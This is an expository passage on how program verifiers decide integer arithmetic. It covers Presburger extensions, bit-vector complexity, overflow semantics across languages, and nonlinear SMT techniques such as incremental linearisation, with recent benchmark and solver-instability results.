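Leonard Lipshitz and A. P. Bel'tyukov independently proved in the 1970s that constraints using divisibility between variables are decidable without quantifiers. Although "x divides y" means that y = qx for some integer q, the formula does not name q, so other constraints cannot refer to it. With quantifiers, we can define m as the least common multiple of x and x + 1 by requiring that both divide m and that m divides every number they both divide. For positive x, this least common multiple is x² + x, so subtracting x gives x². For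 x = 4 it is 20, and 20 − 4 = 16. Multiplication can then be defined using squaring and addition.

The exact complexity of Presburger arithmetic with divisibility but without quantifiers was an open question until 2026. Several researchers had thought it might be in NP. Barros, Cadilhac and Pérez proved in *NEXP-Completeness of Existential Presburger Arithmetic with Divisibility* (2026) that it is NEXP-complete. NEXP is defined like NP, except that certificates and the time to check them may be exponentially long. They show how a short list of divisibility constraints can force one variable, r, to be an enormous multiple of another, x. The constraints fix a chain of ratios 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, in which each ratio after the first is the product of all the earlier ones, plus 2. With t steps, r must equal (2^(2ᵗ) − 1)·x. Two steps give r = 15x, and ten steps give a multiplier with 1,024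 binary digits.

Aleksei Semenov proved in the 1980s that linear arithmetic with the function 2ˣ is decidable, even with quantifiers. But the time needed to decide a formula can grow like a tower of exponents 2^(2^(2^…)) whose height increases with the formula's length. Formulas without quantifiers take far less time, although their solutions can be just as large. The constraints x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2^x₁, x₃ = 2^x₂ and so on give 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 decimal digits, so a list of values is too long to serve as a certificate that a solution exists. Chistikov and colleagues found a procedure that eliminates the variables one at a time and guesses at certain steps, and the record of correct guesses is a short certificate. This puts the problem without quantifiers in NP, even if constraints may also use the remainder of x on division by 2ʸ.

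These two operations are common in low-level code, where 1 << x computes 2ˣ and a mask keeps the last y binary digits of a number. The result does not cover x << y when x and y are both variables, because this multiplies x by 2ʸ.

Philipp Hieronymi and Christian Schulz proved in 2022 that linear integer arithmetic with quantifiers becomes undecidable when formulas can also test for powers of two different bases, such as 2 and 3. Karimov, Luca and colleagues proved in *On the Decidability of Presburger Arithmetic Expanded with Powers* (2024) that the same arithmetic is decidable without quantifiers. One of their examples is the equation 15·3ᵃ − 5·3ᵇ + 2ᶜ = 8, which holds whenever b = a + 1 and c = 3 because the first two terms cancel. The only other solutions (a, b, c) in natural numbers are (0, 3, 7) and (1, 8, 15). To find such exceptions, an algorithm uses a theorem by Alan Baker to compute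 an upper limit on their exponents and then tries all the values up to that limit.

### Code that stays linear

If the company fixes the price at 40 dollars, the purchasing rule becomes linear. Its violation condition is u ≥ 1, 40u ≤ 1000 and u + 40 > 1001. The last inequality requires u ≥ 962, but 40u ≤ 1000 limits u to at most 25, so no violation exists. A budget for several products at fixed prices, such as 40u + 25v ≤ 1000, is also linear.

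The same applies to counters that go up or down by fixed amounts and to most calculations with positions in a list. Binary search computes the middle of two positions as (lo + hi) // 2, which divides by a constant. A linear solver can prove that the result always lies between lo and hi if the integers cannot overflow. Adding 7% tax is also linear, because it multiplies by 107 and divides by 100.

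Some ordinary calculations are not linear. Computing an average, for example, means dividing a sum by a count, and both can vary. A program that stores an image as one long list finds the pixel in row i and column j at position i·width + j. This formula is linear if every image is 1,920 pixels wide, but not if the width is an input.

The purchasing rule with a variable price p contains a product, but p is the only variable that multiplies another. *One-Parametric Presburger Arithmetic has Quantifier Elimination* (2025) extends quantifier elimination to formulas in which one chosen variable may multiply the others. The rule therefore belongs to a decidable class even though the price can vary without limit. An order for two products at separate prices, which costs u·p + v·q, is outside this class.

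How much real code is linear is an empirical question. Bradley and Manna (2007) note in *Calculus of computation* that the example programs in their textbook produce only conditions covered by their decision procedures, although textbook examples are not a fair sample of what programmers write. Stansifer says that Presburger's algorithm and related procedures can settle many of the theorems that arise in checking programs.

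### Loops over linear code

All of this assumes that one can translate the whole program into a single formula. Loops can prevent this, even if every line in them is linear. For natural numbers u and p, this function returns u·p without using a multiplication sign:

```
def total(u, p):
    t = 0
    for i in range(u):
        t = t + p
    return t
```

A program with a few loops of this kind can compute any polynomial D and assert that it is not zero. No algorithm can decide which of these programs are safe, even though their loops always end.

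Much simpler loops are enough if they may also run forever. The register machines from the proof of the MRDP theorem use only linear operations: adding 1, subtracting 1 and testing for zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two registers, or counters, can simulate any number of them. One counter can store several numbers as exponents of different primes. For example, 12 = 2² · 3¹ stores the numbers 2 and 1. To add 1 to the first number, the machine doubles 12 by repeatedly taking 1 from one counter and adding 2 to the other. To test whether the second number is zero, it checks whether 12 is divisible by 3. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether a program with just two unbounded integer variables ever reaches a given line.

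The question is decidable for machines with a single counter. Barros and colleagues show that it is NEXP-complete when the machine can test the counter for zero and add or subtract constants, including unknown constants that stay fixed throughout the run.

To check code with unbounded loops, verification tools need an invariant. The following function buys units at 40 dollars until the budget, a natural number of any size, runs out:

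```
def buy(budget):
    spent = 0
    n = 0
    while spent + 40 <= budget:
        spent = spent + 40
        n = n + 1
    assert 40*n <= budget
```

A suitable invariant is "spent = 40n and spent ≤ budget". It holds at the start, when spent and n are both 0. If it holds before a round, it holds afterwards, because the loop continues only if spent + 40 ≤ budget, and the round adds 40 to spent and 1 to n. When the loop ends, the invariant implies 40n ≤ budget. Each of these three checks is a question in linear arithmetic, so a solver can always settle them once somebody has supplied the invariant.

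A tool can search for invariants by listing all linear formulas and checking each one. It will eventually find a linear invariant that proves the code safe if there is one, but some safe programs have none. Suppose a program adds p to s in a loop that runs u times, then adds u to t in a loop that runs p times, with s and t starting at 0, and finally asserts that s = t. This is safe because u·p = p·u. Between the two loops, the invariant must allow every state that can occur there, so it must allow s = u·p. It must also exclude every other value of s, since any other value would make the assertion fail. The invariant must therefore mean exactly s = u·p, which linear arithmetic cannot express. A tool that allows products in its invariants can express it, but its checks are then nonlinear.

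The alternative is to unroll the loop, copying its body a fixed number of times. If the budget is always 1000 dollars, 25 copies are enough, and a solver can confirm that a 26th round is impossible. With only ten copies, the solver would find any violation in the first ten rounds but could not rule out a later one. When the budget is an input, no number of copies covers every run. The company could make the program stop with an error after 1,000 rounds, and 1,000 copies would then be enough for a complete check, but the program would reject every budget of 40,040 dollars or more.

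## What does putting bounds on the variables make decidable?

If every variable is limited to a stated finite range, an algorithm can completely check constraints that involve multiplication by trying every combination of values. Limiting a loop to 1,000 rounds likewise makes a complete check possible. Trying every combination works for polynomials of any degree and for any other constraint that a program can evaluate. Brossard notes that exhaustive enumeration also decides the semantic properties of whole programs if we limit both the number of steps and the number of states.

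Testing every combination of values is impractical because k 64-bit variables have 2⁶⁴ᵏ combinations. A computer that tests a billion values per second would need about 585 years for one variable. For two variables, a billion of these computers working together would need about 11 trillion years. A practical method therefore has to rule out many combinations at once.

### Translating integers into bits

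The usual method for solving formulas over bit-vectors, which are fixed-width integers, is bit-blasting. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere describe it in *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width* as translating the formula into a circuit of single bits, as in hardware design. A SAT solver, which looks for true and false values that satisfy a Boolean formula, then checks the result.

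Addition translates easily. Each column adds two binary digits and a carry. The sum's digit in that column is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and the next carry is 1 if at least two of them are. A 64-bit addition needs 64 copies of these two rules.

Multiplication follows the method taught in school, which multiplies every digit by every other and adds up the columns. For two numbers with binary digits a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, the digits z₃z₂z₁z₀ of the product are:

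- z₀ is 1 if a₀ and b₀ are both 1;
- z₁ is 1 if exactly one of "a₁ and b₀" and "a₀ and b₁" is true, and the carry c is 1 if both are;
- z₂ is 1 if exactly one of "a₁ and b₁" and c is true, and z₃ is 1 if both are.

For 3 times 3, all four input digits are 1. This gives z₀ = 1, z₁ = 0, c = 1, z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 1, and 1001 is 9 in binary.

A SAT solver guesses some values and works out what follows from them. When two 64-bit numbers are multiplied in full, the solver can work out little about the result from a few known input digits, because a middle column adds up as many as 64 products of digits as well as carries from earlier columns. Addition is easier because each column passes only one carry to the next. The full product has 4,096 products of digits to add up, but SAT solvers can handle much larger formulas, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

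Some of these formulas must be hard for any solver we know how to build, because solving them means factoring large numbers. The constraint x·y = N, with x and y both greater than 1, uses only one multiplication, and any values that satisfy it are factors of N. A solver that was fast on all such constraints could break RSA encryption, which relies on large numbers being hard to factor.

The translation also hides simple algebra. The rule x·y = y·x is elementary, but a SAT solver receives two circuits with different wiring and has to prove that they always agree. Kovásznai and colleagues give the example of checking whether x + y can differ from y + x when x and y are each a million bits long. The question takes 138 bytes to write. With most of the solver's simplifications switched off, bit-blasting turned it into a 103-megabyte circuit and then a one-gigabyte Boolean formula.

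### How hard are bit-vector formulas?

The million-bit example is short because the width 1,000,000 takes only seven digits. Adding one zero to each of the two widths made the problem too large for the tools that Kovásznai and colleagues used. The complexity of solving bit-vector formulas therefore depends on how we measure their length. If a 64-bit variable counts as 64 symbols, satisfiability of quantifier-free formulas is NP-complete. If we write widths in digits, as SMT-LIB does, it is NEXP-complete, because a list of values for the variables can be exponentially longer than the formula.

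When widths are written in digits, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide satisfiability, because NEXP contains problems that provably need exponential time. No one has proved such a strong result for NP-complete problems. But code rarely uses million-bit integers. If no variable is wider than 64 bits, the translation stays reasonably short, and satisfiability is NP-complete however the widths are written.

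Quantifiers make bit-vector formulas harder again, as the table shows.

| How the formula gives widths | Without quantifiers | With quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| one symbol per bit | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| in digits | NEXP-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Jonáš and Strejček (2016) proved the last entry in *On the Complexity of the Quantified Bit-Vector Arithmetic with Binary Encoding*. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time but only polynomially many switches between "for every" and "there is", and it lies between NEXP and the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. A formula cannot contain more switches than it has quantifiers.

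Kenneth Manders and Leonard Adleman proved in the 1970s that deciding whether an equation has a solution can be NP-complete even with only two unknowns. Their problem asks whether αx² + βy = γ has a solution in natural numbers, where α, β and γ are given positive integers. The equation itself bounds the unknowns, since x² is at most γ/α and y is at most γ/β. For 3x² + 5y = 47, x can be at most 3, and trying the four possible values gives a solution with x = 2 and y = 7. If γ has 100 digits and α is small, there are about 10⁵⁰ values of x to try.

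*Quadratic Congruence Polynomial-Time Reduction* explains their proof, which translates 3-SAT into such equations. 3-SAT asks whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable when each of its conditions joins three letters, or their negations, with "or". The case α = 1 shows how the equations can represent true and false. Here x must be small enough, and x² and γ must leave the same remainder when divided by β. Many values of x can meet the remainder condition. For instance, the squares of 2, 7, 8 and 13 all leave the remainder 4 when divided by 15. These four numbers correspond to two independent choices of sign, because each leaves 1 or −1 when divided by 3, and 2 or −2 when divided by 5. With 100 different odd primes in place of 3 and 5, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ such numbers. Roughly, the proof uses each sign to represent whether one letter is true or false.

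### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Knowing that a problem is NP-complete does not establish how much time it takes. Researchers often fill this gap by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with n variables.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm's running time is still 2 to some power, but the power grows like n·log log n/√(log n), a shrinking fraction of n. Many proofs had used the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. One such problem is finding the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, which was supposed to take exponential time in the number of points. These proofs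 no longer support their conclusions, though the conclusions may still be true.

The new algorithm does not help verifiers in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it does a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Even at that size, it would not help much with multiplication. The school method turns two n-bit inputs into a Boolean formula whose number of variables grows like n², so an algorithm slightly faster than exponential in that number is still slower than trying all 2²ⁿ pairs of inputs. *Computational Complexity* makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem, where translation into 3-SAT also adds too many variables.

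The refutation leaves NP-completeness results intact and does not settle whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm (whether P equals NP). In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about circuits that add and multiply. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had seen it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, cites an Oxford researcher's view that P versus NP still needs new methods.

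### Bounding all but one factor

Not every variable needs a range. It is enough to bound all but one factor of each product, because a product with only one unknown factor is linear. Suppose the company accepts only prices from 1 to 100 dollars but sets no limit on the number of units. The purchasing rule's violation condition then splits into 100 linear problems, one for each price:

- at 1 dollar, u ≤ 1000 and u ≥ 1001;
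- at 2 dollars, u ≤ 500 and u ≥ 1000;
- at 100 dollars, u ≤ 10 and u ≥ 902.

None of the 100 linear problems has a solution, so the rule is safe for any number of units. The company does not need to set a price limit, because the rule permits an order only if u is at least 1 and u·p is at most 1000. This means p can never exceed 1000, so checking 1,000 linear problems answers the original question.

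An order for two products costs u·p + v·q, where u and v are the quantities and p and q are the prices. If each price is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, fixing the prices in every possible way gives 10,000 linear problems. With ten products there are 10²⁰. A solver can avoid listing them by writing each price in binary. Seven digits are enough for a price up to 100, so u·p is the sum of the terms u, 2u, 4u and so on up to 64u whose digit is 1. At a price of 5 dollars, for example, u·p = 4u + u. The condition "this term is 8u if the digit is 1, and 0 otherwise" is linear, and ten products need 70 such conditions. The solver may still have to try many combinations of digits, but the problem is back in NP, even though the quantities can be of any size.

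A square counts as two factors, so x² is allowed only if x is bounded. In x·y·z, at least two of the three variables must be bounded.

### Arithmetic that wraps around

Fixed-width integers limit the range of the variables and also change what an equation means when results wrap around. The equation x² + 7 = 0 has no integer solution, because its left-hand side is at least 7. But x = 53 is a solution in 8-bit arithmetic, which discards multiples of 256, because 53² + 7 = 2816 = 11·256.

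The same problem occurs with wider integers. With 9 bits, x = 53 no longer gives zero, because 2816 is not a multiple of 512. But adding 128 to 53 gives 181, which does, because 181² + 7 = 32,768 = 64·512. For any n ≥ 3, if x² + 7 is a multiple of 2ⁿ but not of 2ⁿ⁺¹, adding 2ⁿ⁻¹ to x changes x² + 7 by an odd multiple of 2ⁿ, which makes it a multiple of 2ⁿ⁺¹. Repeating this step as needed up to 32 bits gives x = 479,772,853. The assertion x·x + 7 ≠ 0 therefore holds for every integer in Python but fails for this value in Java if x is a 32-bit integer.

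An integer solution to an equation remains a solution when wrapping drops multiples of 256 or any other number. So if an equation has no solution in wrapping arithmetic, it has none in the integers either. For example, squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so x² + y² can never leave 3. Checking the 16 pairs of 2-bit values therefore proves that x² + y² = 3 has no solution in integers of any size. This doesn't work for inequalities, because wrapping does not preserve order. In 8 bits, 256 becomes 0, which is less than 100.

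A verifier therefore has to know what the language does when a result is too large for its type.

| Language | Default behaviour |
|---|---|
| Python | integers grow, so no overflow occurs |
| Java | the result wraps around |
| C# | the result wraps around, unless the programmer requests a check |
| C | unsigned integers wrap around; for signed integers the standard leaves the behaviour undefined |
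| Rust | the program stops with an error in debug builds and wraps around in release builds |
| Swift | the program stops with an error |

Java therefore approves the earlier order for 65,536 units at 65,536 dollars, while Swift stops the program if u and p are also 32-bit integers there. Stopping, or trapping, can interrupt the company's business, but every run that continues has calculated with the correct integers, so a proof about mathematical integers applies to it. In Rust, an overflow that stops the program during testing can cause a wrong approval in the released version. In C, a compiler may assume that signed overflow never happens and delete a check that the programmer wrote to detect it, so a verifier should treat any signed overflow as a violation. An AI system that translates the rule from Python to Java changes what a verifier has to check, even if the formula looks the same.

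A proof about mathematical integers also applies to Java code if none of the code's arithmetic can wrap around. The purchasing rule can first deny any order in which u or p exceeds 1000, which excludes no order it was meant to permit. If both numbers are also at least 1, their product is at most 1,000,000, which fits into 32 bits, so the proof from (u − 1)(p − 1) ≥ 0 applies.

Isabel, Rodríguez-Carbonell and colleagues (2026), in *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields*, apply the same idea to finite fields, where calculations wrap around at a prime number. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else, use this arithmetic, usually with primes of 64 to 256 bits. The solver looks for linear equations whose values stay too small to wrap around and checks them as ordinary integer equations. Satisfiability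 over a finite field is decidable because each variable has only finitely many possible values. But one of the main algebraic methods, computing a Gröbner basis, can take doubly exponential time in the number of variables. The solver trades completeness for speed, so it sometimes returns "unknown".

### Why no bound works for every equation

Checking a bounded range can settle whether linear constraints have a solution over all the integers, because we can compute a range large enough to contain a solution if one exists. As noted in the previous section, we cannot do this for Diophantine equations in general.

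No algorithm can calculate, for every polynomial D with k unknowns, a number B such that if D = 0 has an integer solution, it has one in which every unknown lies between −B and B. If one could, trying all (2B + 1)ᵏ combinations would decide every Diophantine equation, which the MRDP theorem rules out.

Even a B far larger than the smallest solution would be enough for a contradiction. So for any limit that a program can calculate from an equation, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an equation n symbols long, some solvable equation has no solution within that limit. There must be infinitely many such equations, because if there were only finitely many, a program could store a larger limit for each one.

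Solutions can be this large because, in the proof of the MRDP theorem, their digits record the complete run of a program, and a short program can run for an extremely long time before it stops. A computable limit on the size of the solution would also limit the running time, which would solve the halting problem.

Every equation has a valid limit, namely the size of its smallest solution, or 0 if it has none. But no single method finds a limit for all equations.

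Sums of three cubes show how far a search may have to go, even for a short equation. Consider this function in Python:

```
def check(x, y, z):
    assert x**3 + y**3 + z**3 != 42
```

Mathematicians had searched for sums of three cubes since the 1950s, and by 2016 they had covered all values up to 10¹⁵ in size without finding 42. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution in which all three numbers have 17 digits:

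(−80,538,738,812,075,974)³ + 80,435,758,145,817,515³ + 12,602,123,297,335,631³ = 42

Trying all triples of this size would take more than 10⁵¹ tests. Booker and Sutherland used the identity x³ + y³ = (x + y)(x² − xy + y²), which implies that x + y divides 42 − z³. For each possible value d of x + y, their method finds the numbers z for which d divides 42 − z³ and tests whether matching integers x and y exist. In the solution, d has only 15 digits. The search still took more than a million hours of computing on volunteers' machines.

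In 8-bit arithmetic, a bit-vector solver can quickly solve the same equation with x = 121, y = 1 and z = 0, since 121³ + 1³ + 0³ = 1,771,562 = 6920·256 + 42. This is a false alarm, because Python integers do not wrap and these values do not make the Python function fail. A search through true integers up to 10¹⁵ would report no violation, even though one exists.

The function above is safe for all values up to 10¹⁵, but if that bound is only a setting in the verifier, the function may still fail on larger values. If the code itself rejects larger values, a "safe" verdict covers every input, provided the verifier also models overflow in intermediate results correctly. A company can often write such a limit into the rule and set it far above any real order, for example at a million units.

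## What do solvers do with nonlinear integer constraints in practice?

If the variables are unbounded, a solver may never finish checking a violation condition that contains products of variables. The solver can still be sound if it answers "sat" only after finding values and checking them by ordinary multiplication, and "unsat" only after deriving a contradiction from statements that hold for all integers. When it can do neither, it returns "unknown" or runs until the time limit. A verifier's user therefore sees one of the two verdicts that *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (2018) describes, "verified" or "don't know".

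### Incremental linearisation

Replacing the product u·p with a new variable w makes the purchasing rule's violation condition linear, but the linear solver may then choose a value for w that has nothing to do with u and p. Incremental linearisation corrects these mistakes as they occur:

1. Replace each product with a new variable.
2. Run a linear solver on the result. If it finds no solution, return "unsat".
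3. If it finds values, put them into the original condition. If they satisfy it, return "sat".
4. If they don't, add a linear fact that is true of multiplication but false for these values, and go back to step 2.

The "unsat" in step 2 remains sound because every added fact is true of multiplication, so it never excludes a real solution.

*Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota, 2026) works through the condition x² ≤ x and x ≥ 2. Replacing x² with a new variable q gives the linear version q ≤ x and x ≥ 2, for which the linear solver returns x = 2 and q = 1. This is wrong because q should be 2² = 4. The solver therefore adds the fact "if x ≥ 2, then q ≥ 2x", which is true because x² is x times x. Now 2x ≤ q ≤ x, so x must be at most 0. This contradicts x ≥ 2, so the solver returns "unsat" in the second round.

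For a product of two different variables, solvers use what are called tangent facts. For any fixed numbers a and b,

(u − a)(p − b) = u·p − b·u − a·p + a·b.

If u ≥ a and p ≥ b, the left-hand side is at least 0, so w ≥ b·u + a·p − a·b. This is linear because a and b are particular numbers. With a = b = 1, it becomes w ≥ u + p − 1, which holds whenever u and p are at least 1. The purchasing rule requires w ≤ 1000, so u + p is at most 1001, and the violation condition has no solution. The solver needs only this one choice of a and b, which gives the same inequality as in the proof by hand.

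The solver still has to find that fact. It normally takes a and b from the values it has just tried, which can never be 1 and 1 because a violation requires u + p > 1001. Suppose the linear solver first proposes u = 1000, p = 1000 and w = 0. The tangent fact also holds when u ≤ a and p ≤ b, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. So for all orders with u and p up to 1000, w is at least 1000u + 1000p − 1,000,000, which is at least 2000 if u + p ≥ 1002. That excludes every violation in this range, and two more tangent facts, at (1001, 1) and (1, 1001), exclude the rest.

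In a less lucky run, the linear solver returns 501 and 501, then 502 and 500, and so on along the line u + p = 1002. Each tangent fact excludes only one of the 1,001 orders on that line. To avoid such sequences, solvers add several kinds of facts at once. Dančo and colleagues' solver can also optionally add tangent facts at corners of a box around the values tried so far.

The loop may never end, because there can be infinitely many wrong answers left to exclude.

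### Looking for solutions directly

If a condition has a solution in small numbers, a solver can often find it faster by guessing a range for the variables. The solver assumes, for example, that every variable lies between −8 and 7, and translates the problem into bits, using enough of them that no result overflows. Any solution in this range also satisfies the original condition. If there is none, the solver tries a wider range or another method.

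Local search starts from arbitrary values and changes them one at a time to reduce a cost function, which measures how far the condition is from being true. In *Boosting MCSat Modulo Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic via Local Search*, Lipparini, Hader and colleagues (2025) give the example "b is true and x = y²", starting with b false, x = 4 and y = 1. The initial cost is 4, with 1 for b being false and 3 for the difference between x and y². Making b true lowers the cost to 3, and then raising y to 2 lowers it to 0, which means the condition is true.

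Local search can't prove that no solution exists. On x² = 50, it stops at x = 7, where x² is off by 1, because x² is off by 14 at both 6 and 8. This doesn't rule out a solution further away. *A Hybrid SMT-NRA Solver* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search for real numbers, and that search therefore returns only "sat" or "unknown".

Model-constructing search (MCSat) fixes one variable at a time and keeps track of the values that remain possible for the others. Take three conditions from Lipparini and colleagues:

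- x < 1 or xy = 1;
- xy ≠ 1 or x + 2yz > 0;
- z² > 1.

If the solver chooses x = 1, the first condition requires y = 1. The second then becomes 1 + 2z > 0, so z can't be negative, and the third requires z to be at least 2. The solver picks z = 2 and is finished. When no value remains for some variable, the solver works out which choices caused the conflict, adds a condition that rules out that combination, and revises an earlier choice.

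Combining methods helps solvers solve more problems. Lipparini and colleagues added local search to the MCSat engine of the solver Yices, to suggest which values to try first. With 300 seconds per problem, Yices solved 18,572 of 25,443 problems with local search and 17,755 without it. It also proved slightly more problems unsatisfiable, 5,676 instead of 5,630, although local search alone can't prove any unsatisfiable. The best result came from running two solvers in turn for 150 seconds each, which solved 20,950 problems, more than either solved alone in 300 seconds.

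### The 2026 benchmark results

In August 2026 Dančo and colleagues compared their solver with four established ones on 25,444 nonlinear integer problems without quantifiers. Each solver had 180 seconds per problem. The last column covers 1,100 of these problems, which come from number theory.

| Solver | "sat" | "unsat" | Solved in total | Solved from number theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 12,718 | 6,487 | 19,205 | 118 |
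| MathSAT | 11,177 | 5,200 | 16,377 | 171 |
| Yices | 10,672 | 5,181 | 15,853 | 119 |
| Dančo and colleagues' solver | 8,377 | 5,709 | 14,086 | 586 |
| cvc5 | 8,550 | 4,446 | 12,996 | 157 |

Z3 has a clear lead, solving about three quarters of the problems. The new solver comes fourth overall but second on "unsat", the answer that means "safe" in verification. The table shows its best setting, which includes the extra tangent facts at the corners. Without them it solved 14,011 problems, and 585 to 587 from number theory, depending on the setting.

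Many of the number-theoretic problems ask for three cubes with a given sum. For x³ + y³ + z³ = 79, the new solver found −19, 35 and −33 in about 20 seconds, while the other four ran out of time. It does better because it uses facts about powers, like the one used for x² above. The line 2x lies below x² when x is greater than 2 and above it when x is between 0 and 2, so such lines bound a power from both sides, while a tangent to x² gives only a lower bound.

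The problems come from SMT-LIB, a public library that solver developers use for testing. About nine in ten were generated by VeryMax and AProVE, tools that try to prove that programs terminate. These tools look for a quantity that decreases in every round of a loop, and the solver has to find its coefficients. Dančo and colleagues note that the largest groups of problems often contain hundreds of products but can be solved with small numbers. This favours solvers that guess a range for the variables and translate the problem into bits. Their own solver does not work this way.

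The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a solver can confirm that code is safe. A successful check ends in "unsat", but the 2024 release of the library labels 14,990 of these problems satisfiable, only 5,183 unsatisfiable, and the rest unknown. Program verifiers also usually produce conditions that contain quantifiers and mix integers with other kinds of data. The problems were not chosen to represent AI-written code either.

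### Nonlinear arithmetic in Dafny and Verus

Dafny and Verus turn a program and its requirements into many conditions and send them to Z3. Z3 fails to prove some very simple nonlinear conditions. *The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny* (Ciobâcă, Mercas and colleagues, 2025) shows that with Dafny's default settings, Z3 does not prove that x(x + 1) is always even. The programmer has to split the proof into two cases. If x is even, it equals 2k for some k, and the product is 2·k(x + 1). If x is odd, it equals 2k + 1, and the product is 2·x(k + 1). Once the program contains these equations, Z3 accepts the proof.

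Experienced users keep products away from the solver wherever they can. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine in the VeRAPAk Neural Network Verifier* (2026) describes a Dafny project in which nonlinear arithmetic made Z3 unpredictable. To fix this, the developers put the products and divisions inside functions whose bodies Dafny hides from the solver, and proved the necessary facts about them as separate lemmas.

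In Verus, a programmer can add "by(nonlinear_arith)" to a nonlinear assertion, and Verus then checks it in a separate query that includes only the assumptions listed with it. For the purchasing rule, the programmer might prove (u − 1)(p − 1) ≥ 0 this way. This inequality expands to u·p − u − p + 1 ≥ 0, and the rest of the proof is linear if u·p is treated as a single unknown.

*Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) points out that a timeout doesn't show the programmer which requirement needs a more detailed proof. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a graph algorithm whose proof timed out repeatedly. Hiding large conditions and exposing only the facts needed at each point eliminated 36 timeouts and reduced Z3's resource use from about 2.1 billion units to 144 million.

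Many of these failures don't involve multiplication. Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada (2025), in *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification*, identify quantifiers as the main reason why verifiers fail or take too long. A quantified fact such as "every entry of the list s is even" covers infinitely many cases, and the solver chooses which ones to use by looking for expressions of a certain form, called triggers. In one of their examples, the trigger is is_even(s.index(i)), and Verus fails to prove that s.index(3) leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2 because the proof never mentions is_even(s.index(3)). With the trigger s.index(i), the proof succeeds. More permissive triggers let the solver prove more, but they can also flood it with useless cases.

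*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of how much verified code needs nonlinear arithmetic. The solver it presents, also called Sundance, handles quantifiers and linear arithmetic, but not nonlinear arithmetic, bit-vectors or strings. Those features were enough to express 91.3% of the queries from four recent Verus projects, 93.0% of those from Dafny projects and 97.1% of those from F*, another verification language. These shares probably overstate how linear ordinary code is, because programmers who know that products of variables cause trouble for solvers avoid or hide them.

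Of the queries it could express, Sundance solved 90.2% for Verus, 73.7% for Dafny and 56.7% for F* within 60 seconds, so removing nonlinear arithmetic does not make verification easy. Z3 solved 99.8% of the same Verus queries, but this figure is biased because all the queries come from projects already verified with Z3, whose developers would have rewritten anything it could not prove.

Soundness also depends on the solver's code, and researchers have found bugs in existing solvers. Shah and colleagues note that program verifiers do not check the proofs behind "unsat" answers. Sundance writes out a proof for every such answer, and a separate checker confirmed all but one, on which it timed out. Producing proofs can slow other solvers. When Z3 had to produce them, the share of Dafny queries it solved within 60 seconds fell from 98.0% to 66.5%.

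### Proofs that break after small edits

A proof that worked before may fail after someone renames a variable or moves a function, a problem researchers call instability. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured it by shuffling a query's assertions, which does not change the query's meaning. They ran Z3 and cvc5 on about 60,000 shuffled queries from two kinds of bug-finding tools and a solver competition. They classed a query as unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if the solver finished on some orderings and timed out on others.

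Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. Among queries chosen because at least one solver had timed out on them, as many as 29% in one group were unstable with Z3. In some cases, solving took nearly 16 minutes with the original ordering and almost no time with the best one.

*Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed count for program verifiers. It took 17,043 queries from six verification projects, then renamed symbols, reordered assertions and changed the solver's random seed. With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable overall, and 5.0% in the worst project. These rates are enough to disrupt a large project, since one of the six had 5,600 queries and a single failure can stop work on code that nobody meant to change. The first report of this instability that Zhou and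 colleagues know of concerned nonlinear integer arithmetic.

Updating the solver can break proofs, just as editing the program can. Shah and colleagues report that when Verus moved from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0, proofs broke in its standard library, its tests and six projects that depend on it.

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, traced one common kind of instability to how solvers limit their use of quantifiers. Suppose a query contains the assertions that f(x + 1) > f(x) for every x, that f(0) > 0 and that f(3) < 0. To find the contradiction, the solver has to apply the first assertion at 0, 1 and 2. Each application creates a new expression, such as f(1), to which the assertion applies again, so solvers stop such chains at a set depth. But a solver can sometimes reach f(2) by either a short chain or a long one. In earlier versions of Z3, the recorded depth could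 depend on the search order, so the same query could end in "unsat" or "unknown".

Z3 5.0 counts the depth consistently. In a test of 5,500 runs, using 100 versions of each of 55 difficult queries, "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779.

### Undecidability and cost

Undecidability guarantees that every sound solver fails on some nonlinear conditions, but a timeout alone doesn't show that undecidability is the cause. We can trace failures directly to undecidability only in constructed cases, such as the function fₘ, which encodes the verifier's own code. Most of the failures above have other explanations.

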